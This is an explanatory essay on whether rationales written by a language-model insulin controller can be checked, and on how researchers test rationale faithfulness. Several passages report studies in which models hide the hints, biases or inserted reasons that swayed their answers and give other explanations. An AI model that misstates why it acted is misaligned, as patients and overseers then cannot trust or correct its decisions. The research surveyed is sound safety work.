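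Cinà and colleagues think the comparison is misguided, because medicine requires operators of some equipment, such as X-ray machines, to understand it so that they can control how it fails. They add that trials often study unrepresentative patients and go out of date.

The comparison with drugs has another weakness. Every tablet of a drug is the same, but a controller responds differently to each wearer, and its maker can change it with a software update. A trial is therefore evidence about one version, used by the sort of people who took part. It also only samples R. A hundred people wearing a pump for six months provide about 18,000 days of data, too few to rule out a fault that kills once in 20,000 days. These are good reasons to want more evidence than a trial, but a rationale for each dose doesn't provide it, because rationales also only sample R.

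Holm's own case for explanations is that patients have a right to take part in decisions. He uses an example from Bjerring and Busch in which an AI system recommends that a woman with breast cancer have both breasts removed. A doctor who can only tell her that the system is very accurate can't help her weigh the choice. Holm concludes that such decisions need an explanation as well as validation.

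That is convincing for the operation but harder to apply to a closed loop, where nobody deliberates over 288 doses a day. The shared decisions there are whether to wear the device and what target to set. Reasons for single doses can still help a patient contest them while she is awake. If she reads "because of your recent meal" and has eaten nothing, she can object, whether or not the model actually based the dose on a meal.

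The two sides agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Cinà and colleagues say outright that explainability cannot replace rigorous evaluation, and that nobody has to choose between the two. The two sides still disagree about whether a well-tested system also needs explanations.

### Models that need no separate explanation

Rudin proposes building models that people can follow, such as short lists of rules or formulas with few terms, instead of explaining black boxes. Such a model is its own explanation, so the explanation can't misstate how the model reaches its decisions.

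Rudin argues, in part, that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong", because an explanation that matched the model completely would equal the model, and nobody would need the original. This holds for an explanation meant to cover everything the model does, but it is too strong for an explanation of a single decision. "No insulin, because glucose was below the cutoff" can be entirely true without reproducing the rest of the controller.

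Rudin calls it a myth that simple models are less accurate when the data consist of meaningful, well-organised measurements. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. The team gained far more by reading the results, finding errors in the data and trying again. COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs, is no more accurate than a three-rule model that uses only age and past crimes. Babic and colleagues agree that simple models can suffice for such data, but think that insisting on them for images or genetic sequences could reduce accuracy.

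A standard insulin dose depends on a handful of numbers, which supports Rudin's argument for interpretable models. The best argument for a language model is that it can use what people write, and nobody has a short formula for doing that. If the gain that Li and colleagues found in one virtual patient also appears in real patients, it could justify accepting a model that nobody can interpret.

An interpretable controller isn't necessarily safe. The linear formula that Lops and colleagues used to train their adviser is very easy to understand, but it can still give a dangerous dose. Anyone who reads the formula can see that it has no term for active insulin. The advantage of a readable rule over a readable reason is that people can find such a flaw before any patient receives a dose, and the finding applies to every situation in R.

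### What explanations add to a safety case

Engineers often present their evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and explanations can contribute to one. Safety engineers normally check software against a specification. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2021) explains that this is difficult for a learned model because it has no clear specification set in advance and people can't inspect what it has learned.

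*Explainable AI is Responsible AI* (2023) summarises a case study on predicting when to take an intensive-care patient off a ventilator. The study found two kinds of explanation useful for checking safety at several stages of development. Feature importance estimates how much each input affects the result, and could reveal that a model relies on something irrelevant, such as which ward the patient is in. A counterfactual example gives a change to the input that would alter the output. For an insulin controller, it might be "with 3 units of insulin active instead of 1.5, the dose would have been zero."

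Developers compute counterfactual results from the controller, for instance by changing an input and recording the output. A language model can write the same counterfactual statement without anyone having tested the changed input. The statement is then a prediction about the controller, and it becomes evidence only when someone checks it.

A safety case also shows which claims an explanation can support. *Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) presents a safety case for an artificial pancreas with a learned glucose predictor. It first establishes that the predictions are trustworthy, so that engineers can assess the dosing algorithm separately. Feature importance could support the argument about the predictor by showing, for example, that recent insulin lowers the predicted glucose level. It would not show whether the pump delivers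 the dose it reports.

Cinà and colleagues add that explanations can spare patients pointless trials, because developers can discard a model whose reasons make no clinical sense. Rizzo and colleagues go further and say that nobody should deploy even the most accurate black box without an explanation mechanism. They cite an image classifier that recognised huskies by the snow in the background. Their worry is justified, but the bounded box above shows that the requirement is too broad. If fixed limits make every possible output harmless, the controller's reasoning affects how well the treatment works but not whether it is safe.

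### Doctors also give reasons after the fact

*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) compares AI explanations with those of human experts. Experts' explanations often don't match the process that produced their judgments, but we rely on the experts anyway. People's explanations can also be biased and encourage overconfidence. Critics of AI explanations therefore have to explain why we should hold a machine to a higher standard.

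A doctor who has treated diabetes for thirty years may choose half a unit of insulin at a glance and work out why only when a student asks. But her explanations are a small part of why people rely on her. She has passed examinations and worked under supervision, her colleagues have seen her results, and she can lose her licence. She can also examine the patient and repeat a reading that looks odd. Nobody would let a stranger set the pump just because he could explain insulin doses fluently.

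Hatherley and colleagues accept much of this. They propose combining explanations with information about how the designers built the system, what they did to avoid bias, how reliable it is and where it is known to fail. This information is roughly the machine's equivalent of a licence and a track record, and for a controller it would provide most of the reason to trust it. Babic and colleagues similarly point out that many doctors know little about the trials behind a medicine but reasonably trust it because regulators and other experts have examined it.

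A model's blind spot can endanger more patients than one doctor's, because every pump that runs the model has the same blind spot.

Hatherley and colleagues also describe, in a note, a manager who turns down a proposal because there is no money, when his real reason is that it threatens his own role. The lack of money justifies the refusal, but he would still refuse if money became available, so nobody can use his stated reason to predict what he will do. The same is true of the controller that gives half a unit at every reading near 220. "Because 1.5 units are still active" justifies tonight's dose, but the patient can't tell from it what the controller will do when more insulin is active. A doctor who gave that reason and meant it would change the dose if someone corrected the figure. To find out whether a language model would do the same, someone has to change the figure and run the model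 again.

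## What can a reader check in a rationale, and what can they not?

Patients and doctors usually can't rerun the model. They have the rationale, the dose and perhaps the sensor readings, which are enough to confirm some of the rationale's sentences but not others. Sarkar prints four of LLM-T1D's rationales, each with some of the data behind it, the dose and a reviewer's comment. The table sorts claims from those rationales by what a reader would need to verify them.

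| Kind of claim | Example from LLM-T1D | What would verify it | Can a reader check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact about the input | Glucose is 220 mg/dL | The sensor record | Yes |
| Medical generalisation | Stacked doses can cause low glucose | A guideline or textbook | Yes |
| Arithmetic | 0.75 units is a "conservative" correction | The formula and every number in it | Only with all the numbers |
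| Unseen cause | The last dose "may have been slightly too strong" | A further test, or a question to the patient | Rarely |
| Prediction | The dose won't lead to "crashing" later | Later readings | Only afterwards |
| Why the model acted | It weighed high glucose against active insulin | Running the model again with changed inputs | No |
| General policy | The decision "prioritizes safety" | Many decisions, or the controller's rules | No |
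| Omission | No mention of active insulin | Facts from outside the text | No |

Claims about the input are the easiest to check, but even they can go beyond the data. In one rationale, the model wrote that glucose "has remained elevated for over two hours post-meal". The meal was 150 minutes earlier, so this may only mean that glucose is high now, more than two hours after eating. If it means that glucose was high the whole time, the model had no data to support it, because its input covered only one hour of readings. *If Only My CGM Could Speak* (2026) presents an AI agent that also has to deal with vague time periods when it answers questions about a person's glucose data. Its figures for "afternoon" depend on whether the afternoon starts at noon or at one, so it gives the period it analysed with each answer.

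A reader can easily look up a medical generalisation, but it doesn't tell them much about a particular dose. For example, they can confirm in a textbook that stacked insulin doses can cause low blood sugar in anyone who takes insulin, and still not know whether tonight's dose is too large.

A rationale may also offer a cause that nobody has observed. In one simulated case from Li and colleagues, a 39-year-old woman skipped breakfast and lunch and exercised for long periods, none of which was reported to the model. When her glucose kept falling with little active insulin on record, the model's rationale raised the possibility of unreported exercise, which was correct. In the leaking infusion site case, the rationale attributed the problem to unreported food, which was wrong. Both explanations were plausible, and we know which one was right only because the simulator records the hidden events.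 With a real patient, someone would have to ask her or change the infusion set and see what happens.

A reader can check a rationale's predictions only after the outcome is known. When the same woman's glucose was high on the third day, the model gave only 0.7 units of insulin because an earlier correction had lowered her glucose sharply. Her glucose still fell faster than the model had predicted, and the model cut the background insulin. The check was useful because the prediction was specific. One of LLM-T1D's rationales includes the phrase "Help guide your blood sugar back toward your target range", which fits almost any outcome. A numerical forecast is much easier to check later. Tidepool's *dosing decision*, a format for storing diabetes data, has fields for past readings, forecast readings with their times, and the recommended pump rate. Even when a forecast can be checked, a good outcome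 doesn't prove that the dose was right, since the patient may have eaten something in the meantime.

Sarkar's reviewers accepted a claim they could not check about why the model acted. They wrote that its explanation for the 0.75-unit dose "correctly identifies the key variables influencing its decision". They could see that the variables were in the input and that a doctor would consider them, but they could not see whether changing them would have changed the dose.

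A claim about the controller's general policy needs even more evidence. If a reader checked 100 random decisions and all fitted the claim, exceptions could still make up about 3% of decisions, or eight or nine a day. But a single counterexample would refute a claim such as "this controller never doses when glucose is falling", and software can search the whole log for one.

### Is 0.75 units conservative?

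The most detailed of the four rationales is for a patient whose glucose is stable at 220 mg/dL 150 minutes after a meal, with 0.8 units of insulin on board. The controller gives 0.75 units. The rationale describes the dose as a "conservative correction bolus" that balances the high glucose against the active insulin and avoids stacking. The reviewers agreed that the approach was safe and conservative.

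We can check this against the correction formula from earlier, (glucose − target) ÷ insulin sensitivity factor − insulin on board. Li and colleagues use it in their conventional baseline. *AIDCare* describes a prototype diabetes app whose clinician-supervised dose calculator also uses it. The app adds insulin for any carbohydrates, rules out negative doses and caps the total. *AIDCare* gives 100 to 120 mg/dL as an example target, so 110 is a reasonable choice here. The rationale never gives the remaining value, the sensitivity factor.

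| Sensitivity factor (mg/dL per unit) | Dose from the formula | The actual 0.75 units is | Predicted glucose after 0.75 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.2 − 0.8 = 1.4 units | about half the formula dose | 142.5 mg/dL |
| 71 | 1.55 − 0.8 = 0.75 units | the formula dose | 110 mg/dL |
| 100 | 1.1 − 0.8 = 0.3 units | two and a half times the formula dose | 65 mg/dL |

The last column accounts for both the new dose and the 0.8 units already active, but not for any food still digesting, which would raise all three figures.

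So the same words fit a cautious dose, an ordinary one and one that could cause low blood sugar. At a factor of 100, this dose stacks insulin, contrary to the rationale. All three factors are realistic. By a common rule of thumb, the factor is about 1,800 divided by the units of insulin a person uses in a day, so someone with a factor of 100 uses about 18 units, as many children do. According to its user guide, the Omnipod 5 accepts any factor from 1 to 400.

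The target matters as well. The formula gives 0.75 units whenever

220 − target = 1.55 × insulin sensitivity factor

and many pairs of numbers satisfy this. A target of 150 with a factor of 45 works about as well as a target of 110 with a factor of 71. A reader who has neither number can't work backwards from the dose to find out whether it was reasonable.

None of this shows that the dose was wrong. LLM-T1D learned by imitating another program's doses and doesn't have to follow the formula, and there can be good reasons to depart from it, such as a meal that is still digesting. But "conservative" means smaller than some reference dose, and the rationale doesn't include one. Sarkar's safety layer uses each patient's sensitivity factor, so the system has that number, but the rationale leaves it out.

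It's also unclear how long the 0.75 units is meant to last. The expert program sets an hourly pump rate every five minutes, but the rationale describes a single correction dose. Sarkar doesn't explain how one becomes the other. If the controller gave another 0.75 units five minutes later, the total of 1.5 would exceed the formula dose at all three factors.

### Is this glucose falling?

In another example, the patient's glucose is 165 mg/dL, the trend is given as "falling", and 1.5 units of insulin are on board. The controller gives no insulin. According to the rationale, this is to avoid a low, because the model "detects a fast downward trend". The rationale adds that the last dose may have been slightly too strong and suggests a small snack if the trend persists.

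The input also lists three earlier readings, [150, 130, 200]. Sarkar doesn't state which is the most recent, but another example suggests that the newest comes first. In that example, glucose is 195 and "rising", with a history of [180, 165, 150]. If the newest reading comes first, the patient's glucose rose steadily from 150 to 165, 180 and then 195, which matches the label. In the opposite order, it fell from 180 to 165 to 150 before jumping to 195, which is a much less natural example of a rising trend.

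If the first patient's history is also listed newest first, her glucose fell sharply from 200 to 130, then rose to 150 and 165, so "falling" is wrong. If the history is listed oldest first, her glucose went from 150 to 130, 200 and then 165. "Falling" then fits the latest step, a drop of 35, although her glucose is higher than at the start.

Either way, two neighbouring readings differ by 70 mg/dL, which is 14 mg/dL per minute if they are five minutes apart. In the Omnipod guide, the fastest trend arrow means a change of more than 90 mg/dL in 30 minutes, or 3 mg/dL per minute. The readings may be further apart, the sensor may have been faulty, or Sarkar may have written the example to illustrate the format rather than copying it from a run.

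The reviewers called this explanation "outstanding". If the newest reading comes first, they missed an error they could have found by putting the four readings in chronological order. They may have compared the explanation with the trend label, which it matches. The label was part of the model's input, so the model may have repeated a mistake made by the software that prepared the data. Two readers can therefore check the same rationale against the data and reach opposite conclusions, if one uses the label and the other uses the readings.

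The dose itself was probably right. With a target of 110 and a factor of 50, the formula gives 1.1 − 1.5, which is below zero, so the patient needs no insulin. The result is also below zero for any factor above about 37, whichever way glucose is moving. In a similar example in the Omnipod guide, with a glucose of 180 and 1.3 units on board, the dose is also zero.

The advice given with the dose is more of a problem. If glucose is rising, the patient has less reason to think her last dose was too strong, and cutting the next one could leave her glucose too high. Whether she can safely keep watching for two hours also depends on the missing sensitivity factor. At a factor of 50, the 1.5 active units will bring her glucose down to 90, and she needs no snack. At 100, they would bring it down to 15 unless the meal she ate 90 minutes ago is still raising it, and waiting two hours could be very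 dangerous.

### What the text leaves out

A third rationale is for a patient whose glucose is 210 and rising an hour after a meal. The controller gives 1.5 units, a dose "calculated to be strong enough to lower your glucose without causing a rapid drop". The reviewers found this clinically sound. The printed data show that the last insulin dose was two hours ago, but not its size, and the rationale doesn't mention that dose.

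The right correction depends on the size of the earlier dose. The Omnipod guide treats insulin as wearing off in a straight line, so if insulin lasts four hours, half of a dose is left after two. With a factor of 50 and a target of 110 again, the high glucose calls for 2 units. If the earlier dose was 1 unit, 0.5 is still active and the right correction is 1.5 units, which is what the controller gave. If the earlier dose was 4 units, 2 are still active and the right correction is zero, but the rationale would read just as well.

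A reader with a checklist would notice that the rationale doesn't mention active insulin and could ask about it. They still couldn't tell from the rationale how much there was or whether the model had taken it into account. A checklist also helps only with facts somebody thought to put on it. It might include active insulin, the last meal and recent exercise, but probably not a loose tube or a rounding error in the software.

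### When the pump gives a different dose

The dose in a rationale is the one the model proposed, and LLM-T1D's safety layer can change it after the model has finished writing. If the dose would take insulin on board above the patient's limit, the layer reduces it to what the limit allows. If glucose is low and falling quickly, for example below 100 mg/dL and dropping by more than 2 mg/dL per minute, the layer blocks all insulin except the background flow.

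Suppose the model writes, as in the rationale above, "I am delivering a small correction dose of 1.5 units." The patient has 1.2 units on board and her limit is 2, so the layer allows 0.8 units, and the pump delivers that. The rationale may accurately explain why the model chose 1.5 units, but it doesn't mention the limit, which is why the patient received 0.8.

The mismatch can affect what the patient does next. If she later calculates a correction by hand and counts the full 1.5 units, she will overestimate her active insulin by up to 0.7 units. With a correction factor of 50, that leaves her glucose up to 35 mg/dL higher than she intended. A doctor who reads the log could also conclude that 1.5 units had surprisingly little effect and raise the patient's settings, which is riskier.

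Sarkar says the system could explain the impact of the safety constraints. None of the four printed rationales mentions a limit that changed a dose, and a rationale couldn't reliably include such a change because the model generates it before the safety layer acts.

Templates can have the same problem. OpenAPS's *Understanding the determine-basal logic* shows sample output from an older version of the open-source controller. The reason given is "Eventual BG 95<115, setting -1.15U/hr", but the rate in the same output is 0. A pump can't take insulin back out, so the controller set the lowest rate it could, but the text still gave the calculated rate. The mismatch is harmless here and easy to spot because the output contains both numbers.

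The patient may also absorb less insulin than the pump delivers. The leaking infusion site let through only 15% of the insulin, so a 2-unit dose would have had the effect of 0.3 units. The safety layer can't fix that loss, and the rationale can't include it unless something detects the leak.

A good log records these amounts separately. Li and colleagues' simulated pump recorded 60 requested doses in that case and delivered 59. The pump rejected one request because it came too soon after the previous dose, and logged that reason. OpenAPS uses separate status messages for a rate it has suggested, a rate it has set, and a suggestion it did not act on. For pumps that accept commands from outside controllers, the FDA's *Classification of the Alternate Controller Enabled Infusion Pump* (2022) requires a record of the commands the pump receives and all the drug it delivers. One risk the FDA lists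 is harm from being unable to find the source of a dosing error.

### How to make more of it checkable

The simplest improvement is to print the numbers. For the patient at 220, the text could read: "Glucose 220, target 110, factor 71, 0.8 units active. The formula gives 0.75 units. The model proposed 0.75, no limit applied, and the pump delivered 0.75." Anyone could check that in a minute. If the factor were 100, the text would show a formula dose of 0.3 next to a proposed dose of 0.75, and a reader would know to ask why. The reader still couldn't tell how the model arrived at its dose, but could see that the dose was too big.

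The Omnipod 5 already does much of this for doses that the user requests. Its calculator has a screen that shows the glucose reading, the target, the factor and each subtraction for active insulin, and the guide tells users always to check it before they confirm a dose. Users can't redo every step by hand, though. The calculator adds up to 30% more correction insulin when glucose is rising quickly and takes away up to 100% when it is falling quickly. The screen labels this adjustment, so the user knows that one was made, but the guide doesn't give the rule for choosing the percentage. The system also adjusts its figure for active insulin according to its own estimate of the patient's needs, which turns 2 units into 3 in one of the guide's examples.

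Developers can also have ordinary software calculate the numbers before the language model writes anything. In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026), a Python program calculated average glucose, time in range and similar measures from the sensor data. The language model GPT-5.1 then received the results and wrote answers to patients' questions. The model does no arithmetic in this setup, but it can still copy a number wrongly or draw a poor conclusion from it. Filling in a template from the logged values also avoids copying errors, but it produces stiffer prose.

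If a model does write the text freely, software can compare it with the record. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Healthcare LLMs with Granular Fact-Checking and Domain-Specific Adaptation* (Zeba, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker that uses no language model. It splits a hospital summary into single statements and compares each one with the patient's records, using fixed tests for numbers, dates and negation. On 3,786 statements from 104 summaries, 11% of the statements it picked out were wrong picks (a precision of 0.89), and it missed 18% of those it should have picked out (a recall of 0.82). That is too many errors to let the checker approve doses by itself. Insulin rationales should be easier to check, since they are short and most of their facts are numbers already in the log.

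*VeriFact* (2025) also splits clinical text into individual claims and labels each one as supported, not supported or not addressed by the patient's records. The claim "elevated for over two hours" would be labelled "not addressed" if the input covered only one hour. A language model assigns the labels, and in the published test the same model had also written the summaries, so it could miss its own errors. Even so, its labels agreed closely with those of clinicians.

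Sarkar's design includes a check of this kind too. A small program looks for contradictions between the text and the dose, such as a large dose alongside the words "glucose is falling rapidly". If it finds one, the system discards the dose, returns to a low preset flow and alerts a person. Sarkar gives no results for this program, so we don't know how many contradictions it catches or how often it raises a false alarm. It would also have missed the error for the patient at 165, because a dose of zero is consistent with falling glucose. To catch that error, the program would have to compare the word "falling" with the readings, and it would need data showing which reading came last.

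## How do researchers test whether a rationale is faithful?

Since a reader can't check a rationale's account of why the model acted, researchers test it by changing something and running the model again.

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, give an example of why reading a rationale isn't enough to tell whether it is faithful. They asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified to be a nurse. Across 100 trials, the model chose the woman 74% of the time. Its explanations cited skills, personality and age, but never gender. When the researchers swapped the genders and changed nothing else, the model chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time, which showed that gender affected its choices.

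Sometimes a detail that no reader would think of changes a model's answer. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, gave a large Qwen model a sentence about an older man sweeping the ground while someone enters a building. The model gave a 99.8% probability that the sentence didn't settle whether the man was outdoors. When they called the building "greyish", the model gave a 93.8% probability that he was outdoors. Its explanation mentioned the sweeping but not the colour.

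Siegel and colleagues distinguish between whether an explanation accurately reports what influenced a decision and whether it helped produce that decision. Researchers use hint tests and changes to the input to check the report's accuracy, and they edit the reasoning text to check whether it had any effect.

### Hint tests

In a *hint test*, the researcher asks a question, records the answer, and asks again with a cue that points to a particular wrong answer, such as "a Stanford professor believes the answer is C". If the model switches to C, the cue very probably caused the switch, and the researcher checks whether the reasoning text mentions the cue. If it doesn't, the text has left out something that changed the answer. If it does, the test shows only that the text was accurate about that cue on that question.

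To test an insulin controller, researchers might add the cue "usually gets 2 units at this time" to the record of a patient who needs half a unit. If the controller then raises the dose to 2 units but its rationale discusses only her glucose, the rationale is unfaithful.

Young (2026) recounts the method's history in *Lie to Me*. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues found in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* that an answer suggested by a supposed expert could sway models whose reasoning never mentioned it. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

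Young's own study tested 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times and acknowledged the hint in their reasoning in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

These figures look much better than the 2025 ones, but they don't show that models have improved. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice its earlier result. Young suggests the score rose because the new hints were more explicit, the judge counted more things as an acknowledgment, and the model itself may have changed.

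The share of reasoning texts rated faithful depends heavily on the judge, even within the same study. Young's main judge, a language model, decided whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second method first searched for phrases such as "the professor believes" and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of models. For hints from a professor, the main judge rated 53.9% of the texts faithful and the second method 97.3%. The difference could come from texts that mention the professor in passing and then argue for C on other grounds.

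Which text people see also matters. By a rough keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning texts but only 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. A patient reading a pump's display would probably see something like the final answer.

### Removing or changing an input

An *ablation test* removes something the rationale cites and checks whether the output changes. LLM-T1D gave one patient 0.75 units of insulin, and its rationale was that this avoided stacking insulin on the 0.8 units already active. A tester would delete the 0.8 figure from the input and run the model again. If the dose stayed at 0.75, the figure probably hadn't determined it. If the dose changed, the figure mattered, though not necessarily in the way the rationale described.

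Neither result is conclusive. Deleting the active insulin figure might leave the dose unchanged because the model can calculate the figure from a list of earlier doses. Or the dose might change only because the model was never trained on inputs with that field blank.

A control run helps with the second problem. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) applies the method to models that answer questions about pictures. An image editor removes one object, such as a backpack, and the researchers check whether the answer changes and whether the explanation mentions the object. As the control, they had the editor redraw 500 pictures without removing anything. When one model answered before explaining, removing an object changed 9.4% of its answers, but redrawing alone changed 3.6%. Someone testing an insulin controller could likewise reword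 the line about active insulin without changing its value, and count how often the dose still changes.

*Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (2023) uses an insertion test. It adds words to the input that change the model's answer, then checks whether the explanation mentions at least one of them. A model can pass this test by repeating its whole input in the explanation. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) therefore measures the correlation between how much the added words affect the model's prediction and whether the explanation mentions them. To score well, explanations must mention the words that had a large effect and leave out those that had little.

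Matton and colleagues change whole concepts instead of words. A second language model lists the concepts in a question and rewrites it with one of them altered or removed. The tested model then answers each version 50 times, which gives two numbers for each concept:

effect = how far the answer probabilities shift when the concept changes

mention = how often the explanations imply that the concept mattered

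The faithfulness score is the correlation, across all the concepts in a question, between each concept's effect and how often the explanations mention it. It is 1 if mentions are exactly in line with effects, and negative if the explanations tend to mention the concepts that matter least.

One test question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale, and asks which is "generally incompetent". The men's wealth had an effect of 0.64 on GPT-4o's answers, but its explanations never mentioned wealth. They always mentioned the men's tasks, which had an effect of only 0.03. The faithfulness score for this question was −0.34, with a 90% interval from −0.92 to 0.28, which is too wide to conclude much from one question.

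The hidden influence here was partly caution. GPT-4o almost always declined to choose between the men, explaining that the question was ambiguous. But when the researchers removed the information about wealth, the model often chose the man who had asked for help. Matton and colleagues think safety training had taught it to avoid judging people by social group. An unfaithful explanation can therefore omit a sensible rule as well as a prejudice.

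Across 30 such questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. The intervals overlap heavily, so the ranking could easily change with more questions. Studies disagree about whether larger models are more faithful. Siegel and colleagues tested 75 models with inserted words and found that larger models were more faithful within each family. Young found almost no relation between size and faithfulness across 12 models. Developers therefore can't assume that a bigger model will give more faithful rationales.

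This method works only if the concepts can change independently, but insulin on board depends on earlier doses. If a tester raises insulin on board from 0.5 to 1.5 units without changing the list of earlier doses, the input is inconsistent. The tester has to change both, and then can't tell which one the model used.

### Two hundred changed inputs

In a hypothetical test, a researcher takes 200 inputs to an insulin controller and changes only the insulin on board in each. She records whether the dose changes and whether the rationale for the changed input cites insulin on board.

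| | Rationale cites insulin on board | Rationale doesn't cite it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose moves | 66 (55%) | 54 (45%) | 120 |
| Dose doesn't move | 56 (70%) | 24 (30%) | 80 |

The 66 cases are consistent with a faithful controller, but some may have occurred by chance, because this controller cites insulin on board in 61% of its rationales overall.

The 54 cases are the clearest failures, since insulin on board changed the dose and the rationale left it out.

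In the 56 cases, the rationale cites a factor that seems to have made no difference, but the researcher should check each case before counting it as a failure. For example, if glucose is 100, the right dose is zero whether 1 or 2 units of insulin are active. "Insulin is still active" may be a real reason for giving none, even though low glucose would have been reason enough.

In the 24 cases, the rationale is consistent with what happened, but these cases may be the most dangerous. The patient described earlier has a glucose of 220, a target of 120 and a sensitivity factor of 50. If her insulin on board rises from 0.5 to 1.5 units, her dose should fall from 1.5 units to 0.5. If the controller still gives 1.5 units and its rationale never mentions insulin on board, the rationale is faithful, because the controller did ignore insulin on board, but the dose is too high.

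The same table can produce very different scores. The share of dose changes that the rationale explains is 55%. If only the 54 omissions count as failures, out of all 200 inputs, the score is 73%. The correlation between moving and citing, called the phi coefficient, is slightly negative:

φ = (66 × 24 − 54 × 56) ÷ √(120 × 80 × 122 × 78) = −0.15

The dose changed in 54% of the cases where the rationale cited insulin on board and 69% of the cases where it didn't. If citations and dose changes were unrelated, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in 30. A mention of insulin on board is therefore weak evidence that it *didn't* affect the dose. If the controller cited insulin on board every time, it would score 100% on both of the simpler measures, but a reader would learn nothing from the citations.

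The picture study ran into this problem. Its eight models scored between 86% and 96% on the measure that gives 73% here, mainly because removing an object seldom changed the answer, and an unchanged answer can't count as a failure. The correlations were much lower. On the two sets of pictures, they averaged 0.30 and 0.26 for explanations written after the answer, compared with 0.20 and 0.13 for reasoning written before it. Post-hoc explanations are therefore not necessarily less accurate, although 0.30 is still a weak correlation.

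Suppose the developers fix the controller so that it cites insulin on board in all 120 cases where the dose changes and in none of the other 80. That would be an improvement, but the controller could still be adding half a unit every evening without mentioning the time. In Young's study, Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged 96.4% of the hints about an automated grader but only 24.2% of those from a professor. Factors can also act together, and a controller with 20 inputs has 190 pairs to test. Researchers also have to think of a factor before they can test it, which is hard when a word like "greyish" can change an answer.

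### Editing the reasoning text

To find out whether a model uses its chain of thought, researchers keep the input fixed and edit the reasoning. If the answer changes with the edit, the reasoning has some control over it; otherwise, the model probably has another way of reaching the answer. Lanham and colleagues tested Claude models this way in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), by cutting the reasoning short, adding mistakes and paraphrasing it. According to Young, the reasoning's influence on the answer varied substantially from task to task.

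Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measure the effect of a single step. They put an error into it, discard the steps after it, and see what happens to the margin by which the model favours the right answer:

margin lost (%) = 100 × (margin before − margin after) ÷ margin before

On school arithmetic problems, Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-Coder lost about 96% of their margin and Gemma 2 lost 61%. On logic puzzles, Gemma 2 answered 99% correctly, but its margin grew by about half when the reasoning contained an error, so its right answers didn't come from the written logic.

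A small loss is harder to interpret. Ye and colleagues discard everything after the error, so a small loss at step ten could mean that the model ignores its reasoning or that the first nine steps were enough.

In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning that gave a reason to avoid an expected name, such as Einstein. The models included the expected name more than 99% of the time without the insertion, and between 7% and 44% of the time with it, depending on the model and the reason given.

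The researchers then asked the models why the name was missing. The models reported the inserted reason in 1% to 18% of replies when it was hatred of humans, and in 14% to 71% when it was milder, such as pseudoscientists' use of Einstein's name. Otherwise they gave unrelated reasons, such as wanting a range of scientific fields. The true rates may be somewhat higher, because the researchers seem to have asked the question after every altered run, even when the model had listed the name anyway.

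Text inserted into a model's reasoning can steer its answer, but this doesn't prove that the model's ordinary reasoning usually does. Still, a model could choose a dose because of its written reasoning and then give the patient a different explanation, so the controller's log should keep the original reasoning as well as any later summary.

### Editing a step with a known consequence

After most edits to a free-text rationale, nobody can say exactly how much the answer *should* change. Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, avoid this problem by using tasks in which a fixed rule turns an intermediate step into the answer. In one task, the model grades a chemistry answer by marking each item on a list true or false, with a set number of points per item, and then gives the total. The researchers then change some items and ask for the new total, which has only one correct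 value.

An insulin controller could fill in a similar worksheet:

220 − 120 = 100, and 100 ÷ 50 = 2 units

2 − 0.5 units still active = 1.5 units

If a tester changes the 0.5 in the worksheet to 1.5, the dose has to drop to 0.5 units. A controller that still gives 1.5 units isn't using its worksheet.

Somov and colleagues tested 12 models on four tasks. They counted how often a model's answer matched its own worksheet, then how often it matched both before and after an edit to the worksheet. On three of the tasks, the second figure was about 20 percentage points lower on average. The largest drop came from a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, which had to predict a computer program's output by tracing it line by line. Its answers matched its traces 74% of the time, but matched before and after the edit only 16% of the time. The model was probably working out the answer directly from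 the program.

The models were also more likely to follow an edit that introduced an error than one that corrected an error. That would be a problem for a doctor trying to fix a controller's worksheet. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because researchers can correct only the worksheets that a model got wrong, and those may come from harder questions.

Telling the models to trust the edited worksheet above everything else helped little. Training them to follow edits helped more, but unevenly. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 52% to 73% on chemistry marking but stayed at about 30% on fact-checking. The most reliable fix was to have the model pass its worksheet to an ordinary program that computed the answer. This reduced the gap to less than 3 points in most cases.

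The same fix would work for an insulin worksheet, provided that the model enters the right value for insulin on board.

### Probing the model's activations

Researchers can also look at a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They train a *probe*, a simple classifier, to predict some fact from those numbers. If a probe could recover insulin on board from a controller's activations, that information would be present in the model. If it couldn't, the information might be missing or stored in a form the probe can't read.

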